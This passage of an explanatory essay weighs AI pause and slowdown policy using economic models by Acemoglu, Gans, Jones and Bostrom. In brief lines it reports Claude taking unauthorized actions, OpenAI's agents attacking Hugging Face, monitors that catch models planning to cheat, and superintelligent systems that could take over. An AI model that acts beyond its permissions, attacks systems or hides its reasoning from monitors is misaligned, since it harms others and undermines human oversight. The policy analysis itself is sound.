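The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the dispute about testing leaves its power over unreleased models unclear. In the United States, Amodei wants a new law that could let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. The centre would need staff who can judge technical evidence at short notice, and a government could not train them during an emergency.

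A power to halt AI is worth little if officials won't use it. Suppose the law and its staff cost 1 unit a year, the chance of an emergency is 5% a year, and a halt would reduce the loss from 100 units to 40. If officials always used the power in an emergency, it would save an average of 3 units a year. If they used it only a quarter of the time, it would save 0.75 units, less than it costs. It breaks even if they use it a third of the time.

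American officials might well hesitate, since Trump has said that regulation should not stifle AI, but a law can outlast the people in office when it passes.

Another solution is a delay that starts automatically, so that nobody needs the courage to order it. In the second of two essays, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help develop its successors, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, which exempts safety research.

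An automatic wait delays a model's use in research even when the model is harmless. If a company finished a frontier model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each one out of that research for about half its time as the company's newest model. A 14-day wait would keep it out for about 8% of that time.

Officials could also abuse the power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never discusses controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies to shape the rules to keep smaller ones out. In the example, if the power leads to one needless halt every ten years at a cost of 5, officials would have to act in half of all real emergencies, instead of a third, for the power to break even.

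A law can reduce this danger by limiting an emergency order to a few weeks, requiring officials to publish their evidence, and leaving any extension to a court. It can also limit orders to the training and release of new frontier models, so that they do not shut down services people already use. These limits make the power harder to abuse, but a court that demands too much proof could end a halt that was needed.

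### Commitments that take effect later

A developer can promise to stop, or to add a particular safeguard, once its models reach a stated ability. It gives up little if they never reach it. Rivals may also find it easier to agree on such a rule before they know which of them will reach that ability first.

Others have little reason to rely on a developer's promise if the developer can rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 included a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company dropped that promise 29 months later, in version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

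Yet Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company paused some training that summer, although it had previously said it would not need to if its safety guardrails were followed. OpenAI's written thresholds also seem to have had some influence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework as signs of growing risk.

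Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge suggests that a pledge to pause is more likely to last if it applies only when rivals pause too. Suppose there are five developers, and each pause reduces the risk by an amount worth 2 to each of them. A developer loses 10 if it pauses alone, because customers leave for its rivals, but only 3 if all five pause. A developer that has promised to pause regardless of its rivals, and does so alone, gains 2 and loses 10, so it has a strong reason to break the promise. If all five pause, each gains 10 and loses 3.

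A developer could still gain 8 instead of 7 by secretly continuing its work while the other four paused, but it would gain nothing if the others noticed and resumed theirs. A mutual commitment is much more likely to last if the developers can check on each other, which is one use for embedded evaluators and chip tracking.

Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Legislators could also set rules for all developers at once. Amodei proposes letting regulators block any model that exceeds a capability threshold without matching safeguards. California's law is weaker, because it requires developers to publish a safety framework but lets them revise it.

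### Safety research

Amodei thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to make AI safer. He wants them to run their systems more carefully, train models to behave as people intend, learn what happens inside those models, and test them better. Some of this work has to happen in sequence, so it cannot all wait for a pause. Even if the danger proves small, some of the work will have made ordinary products more reliable.

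A company that moves staff from building more capable models to safety work also slows itself down. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees by November, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others. If the risk proves small, it can move them back, but it will have lost some progress on its products.

Some safety research preserves a choice that developers could otherwise lose by accident. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can sometimes catch a model that plans to cheat. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company measures this during training and before release. A new training method might make models more capable but their reasoning unreadable. Once a developer had built its products around that method, going back would be expensive, like scrapping a new power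 plant. Anthropic now assesses how major new methods affect safety and monitoring before it uses them in training.

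## How large should a hedge on frontier AI be?

In the ten-unit example, the best early cut is 10pk/(1 + pk), where p is the probability of the bad state and k is the catch-up cost. If p is 5%, it is 0.5 units when k is 1, 5 units when k is 20 and 8.3 units when k is 100. People who agree that an AI catastrophe has a 5% chance could therefore want anything from almost no restraint now to nearly the maximum, depending on how high they think the catch-up cost would be.

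Disagreement about k can matter more than disagreement about p. Someone who is certain of the danger, but thinks correcting course late costs no more than doing it early, should cut 5 units now. Someone who thinks the danger has a 5% chance of being real, but puts k at 100, should cut 8.3.

People also disagree about how much restraint costs and whether a warning will come in time. If early cuts cost c times as much as in the original example, the best early cut is 10pk/(c + pk). If a timely warning would make late correction cheap, k becomes an average of its values with and without the warning. The table starts with p at 5% and k at 20, then changes one belief at a time.

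| Change in belief | Best early cut |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| The chance of danger is 0.5% | 0.9 |
| The chance of danger is 50% | 9.1 |
| Early restraint costs ten times as much | 0.9 |
| Half the time, a warning comes early enough to lower k to 1 | 3.4 |
| Nine times out of ten, such a warning comes | 1.3 |

These numbers illustrate the dispute, but they don't estimate the right amount of restraint, because nobody has measured p or k for AI. Several economists and one philosopher have built fuller models, with recommendations ranging from an immediate launch to an immediate halt. Each model's recommendation depends on one or two assumptions.

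### Adopting slowly while people learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to have very harmful uses. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. If a disaster comes, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. The planner starts with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming and lowers it after each year without one. By their formula, it falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

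The planner lets the safest sectors switch first and the others follow as the fear fades. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

In this model, a technology that improves faster takes longer to reach every sector because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a delay of a few decades loses only a small part of them.

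Adoption is slow partly because the new technology is at first no more productive than the old one, so sectors gain nothing by switching. The model's formula implies that no sector should adopt it for about 18 years in the first case and nine in the second, so the faster-improving technology is adopted sooner but spreads more slowly. The model also assumes that the technology keeps improving while nobody uses it, as clean energy did in the climate models that favoured delay. If developers need customers to pay for their research, waiting does more harm than the model implies.

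How fast the planner should adopt the new technology depends on how the harm compares with the benefits and whether people can undo adoption. If every sector could switch back, the planner would adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one. If a disaster did less harm than the technology's output was worth, faster growth would call for faster adoption. In the model, a permanent ban is never optimal, because after enough years without a disaster it becomes safe for every sector to switch.

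Unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on each sector could correct this, but it might have to be very large. If a disaster in some sector would do outsiders yearly harm worth twice the sector's output, the tax would start at about 71% of output with the slower growth and 500% with the faster, which amounts to a ban. If regulators cannot set a separate tax for each sector, they can do some good by delaying the technology's use in the most dangerous ones.

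### Learning by using

The planner in that model learns at the same rate however few people use the technology. Gans's *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) finds that the case for delay depends on this assumption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives his examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory, including misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. If people can discover such harms only by using AI, they learn nothing about them by waiting. Faster adoption is then generally better, especially when people can reverse it.

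Suppose one use of AI brings a gain of 1 a year if it is harmless and a loss of 5 a year if it is harmful. It has a 20% chance of being harmful, and people can find out only by trying it for a year. The later years together count for 20 times as much as the first. The trial year has an expected loss of 0.2. If people can stop after bad news, the trial is still worth 15.8 overall, because it gives them an 80% chance of later gains totaling 20. If they cannot stop, it is worth −4.2.

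Gans's argument suits harms that are frequent and limited, such as students learning less. It is much weaker for a rare catastrophe, because a year's trial would probably not reveal the danger and might even cause the catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption could either raise the risk or teach people how to use the technology safely, and they leave the question to later work. A government could reasonably follow Gans on AI tutors but be slower to let AI systems run power grids.

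A regulator may not know how developers learn about harm, so in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo look for rules that work however developers learn. They find that a simple rule can give the best worst-case result. It combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on how much a developer may experiment.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study developers who ignore the harm their algorithms may do to others. They find that requiring official approval or testing is not enough. If testing is cheap, requiring it and also making developers liable for harm comes close to the best outcome, even when a developer cannot pay for all the harm. In their model, whether a government can allow new systems without taking on too much risk therefore depends largely on the cost of testing.

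### Growth against the risk of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simple model that opens Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, and each year carries a small risk of killing everyone. People should continue as long as:

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

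A year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption to the average American, since official valuations imply roughly $250,000 for a year of life and yearly consumption is around $40,000. The left side therefore reaches 10% when the risk is about 1.7% a year. At a risk of 1% it is 6%, so people should use AI, and at 2% it is 12%, so they should stop immediately.

If they do start, how long they continue depends on η in the discounting formula, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. When η is higher, the value of a year of life rises faster with income, and further growth stops being worth the risk sooner. The table assumes a risk of 1% a year. The row for η = 1.45, the value in ordinary DICE, applies Jones's formula to a case he did not report.

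| η | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.45 | 9 | 2.4 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Nordhaus and his successors argued about η because it changes the price of carbon. For AI, a modest increase in η changes the best choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to running only a brief experiment. When η is 2 or more, even infinite consumption would make people only somewhat better off, so it cannot justify a large risk.

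If AI also lowers ordinary mortality, Jones finds that people may accept large risks even when η is high, because both the benefit and the loss are then in years of life. He calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up", and the simple model omits learning and safety research. Houlden's extension of the model allows for a pause, and a correction posted in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

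### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes AI development as given and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. He starts from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. He gives no weight to future generations in his main case.

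That case assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of output each year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones varied the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Change | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
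| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The best level of spending is zero if the risk is small enough or if spending reduces it too little. With the other values unchanged, Jones's formula gives zero when the risk is below about 0.24%. He also ran ten million simulations with the values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. In nearly two thirds it was at least 1%, which in the United States would be almost $300 billion a year.

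The effectiveness of spending is the least certain part of the model. Jones assumed a wide range for it, and nobody has evidence of what the hundredth billion dollars of safety research would achieve. A small field also cannot absorb so much money quickly, as the earlier example of training researchers showed. The result is still a good argument that a 1% risk deserves far more than a token effort. It is little help in deciding whether to slow AI down, because the model does not include that option.

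### When to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches the conclusion most favourable to speed. He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching gives people a longer life on average as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

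People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In the table, from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the rows show the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year, and the columns show the starting risk.

| Safety progress per year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
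| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 14 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

Each year of waiting carries a 2.5% chance of dying from ordinary causes. If launching the AI now has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and research cuts that risk by 10% a year, then one year's research raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%. That relative gain of 2.5% barely offsets the chance of dying during the wait. If the starting risk is 50%, the chance of a safe launch rises from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, and waiting is clearly worthwhile. Even then, launch comes after nine years, when the risk of killing everyone is still 19%.

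The answer thus depends mainly on the rate of safety progress and the length of the life that people stand to gain. Discounting shrinks the value of the later centuries of that life. With no safety progress and a risk of 50% or more, discounting at 3% a year changes the model's optimal policy from launching now to never launching.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study that system directly. Many of his cases therefore favour moving quickly to that point and pausing there for a few months or years. This plan works only if developers can contain the finished system during the pause and competition doesn't prevent them from pausing.

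He also notes that effective treatments for ageing developed without superintelligence could make it best to wait much longer, perhaps 50 years, but he does not estimate how likely they are. The new paper also leaves out future generations, which matters even more. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays can be justified if they lower the risk of extinction and if people who do not yet exist also count. He cautions that the new paper does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

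### What the rival positions assume

The public debate has four main positions. Their supporters rarely state values for p or k, so the beliefs in the table are inferred from their recommendations and stated reasons.

| Position | Chance of catastrophe | Correcting course late | Cost of delay | Warning in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no restraint | Low, or the same whatever one country does | Cheap | Very high | Likely |
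| Resilience | Too uncertain to guide policy | Cheap if society prepares | High | Likely, because adoption is slow |
| Deliberate slowdown | Serious | Expensive, but research can make it cheaper | Acceptable for months | Already arriving |
| International halt | Very high with current methods | Impossible | Small compared with extinction | Unlikely |

**Little or no restraint.** In September 2026, on the day he signed the White House accord, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. A few days earlier, he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

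The best case for this position starts with the lives that better medicine could save. Restraint may also fail to improve safety. If a Chinese company would build the same system six months later, an American pause delays the danger by six months and changes who controls the system. Someone can therefore believe that the risk is serious and still oppose a pause by one country. Bostrom warns that a pause may come too early and discredit later ones, or push the work into secret military programmes. Computing power may also accumulate during the pause, making progress more abrupt afterwards.

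The argument about rivals would be much weaker if there were a reliable way to verify what China was doing, or signs that Chinese developers slow down when American ones do. The argument about benefits would be weaker if the medical gains came mostly from specialised systems that restraint on frontier AI would not affect. An accident that spread too fast to contain would be evidence against the belief that people can fix problems as they appear.

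Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Laboratories may improve their systems quickly, but hospitals, banks and factories take a long time to reorganise around them, which gives people time to notice problems. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience by strengthening defences where attacks would hit. For example, an AI model cannot detect whether an email it writes will be used for sales or fraud, but a mail filter can often stop the fraud. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because this concentrates power and makes everyone depend on those companies never failing.

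In the example, resilience lowers k. With p at 5%, reducing k from 20 to 2 lowers the best early cut from 5 units to 0.9. Defences against fraud, hackers and epidemics are useful even if AI proves harmless, so people who disagree about p can agree to pay for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends on slow adoption and on small failures coming before large ones. The July attack on Hugging Face is evidence on both sides, because the company kept operating but OpenAI was slow to trace the attack to its own agents. The evidence against their position would be stronger if institutions quickly gave AI systems control over dangerous operations without human checks, or if a disaster happened without smaller accidents before it.

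In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for countries to cooperate. Acemoglu and Lensman's result on companies supports his call for coordination, because a company that bears only part of the harm will move too fast unless rules bind its rivals as well. But his company, Anthropic, is among the leaders, and a slowdown could protect its position, so its support for such rules is weak evidence that they are needed.

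The value of a slowdown depends on how much safer AI becomes during it. In Bostrom's model, at a 20% risk, the best wait is 2.6 years if research removes half of the remaining risk each year, but zero if it removes only 1%. Nobody has measured this rate for real systems. Anthropic's pauses are a chance to try to measure it, if the company publishes what its researchers achieved in the extra weeks and lets outsiders check it. If they achieved very little, supporters of a slowdown would have to choose between going faster and stopping for much longer. They would also have reason to reconsider if rivals used the time to catch up without adopting the same safeguards.

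**An international halt.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to Bostrom, they want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing facilities behind it and research into better algorithms. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks chips and bans research leading towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI applications.

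Their central argument is that the first superintelligent system has to be safe, because nobody will survive a failure to try again. Researchers can test their methods only on weaker systems, or on systems that are not yet in a position to take over, and a method that works on those may fail on a superintelligent system that can take over. On this view k is infinite, and in the ten-unit example all of the cut should come now.

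Stopping can be justified without near-certainty of disaster. In Jones's simple growth model, a risk of 2% a year is enough to justify stopping immediately for every value of η he tried. But that model leaves out the possibility that AI lengthens lives. Bostrom's model includes this possibility and, without discounting, favours an immediate launch even at a 95% risk with no safety progress, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life is worth more on average than 40 years. People who find that gamble absurd probably object to how he adds up years of life, or give weight to future generations, more than they dispute his estimate of the risk.

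The case for a halt also depends on whether it would work. If countries could hide large training runs, a ban would mainly restrain those that obeyed it, so the case would be weaker if a trial of chip tracking failed to find such runs. Yudkowsky and Soares should become less pessimistic about the danger itself if researchers could consistently predict how each new generation of AI would behave before training it, even as the systems grew more capable. They could still reply that a system able to overpower people differs from all its predecessors. That may be true, but then no test on a weaker system could fully answer them, and a halt that waited for such an answer might never end.
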